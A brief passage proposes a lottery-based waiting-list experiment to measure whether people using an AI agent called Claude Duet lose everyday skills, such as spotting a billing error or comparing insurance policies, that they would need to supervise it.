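Researchers could combine the two by using a waiting list such as the one for Claude Duet. Anthropic could draw lots to decide who gets access now and who gets it in six months. Researchers could then compare the two groups' missed deadlines, spending and free time, knowing that people had not chosen their own group. At the end, they could switch the agent off for a week and ask everyone to find an error in a bill and compare two insurance policies. If the people who had used the agent did worse, they would have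 lost some of the ability they need to supervise it.
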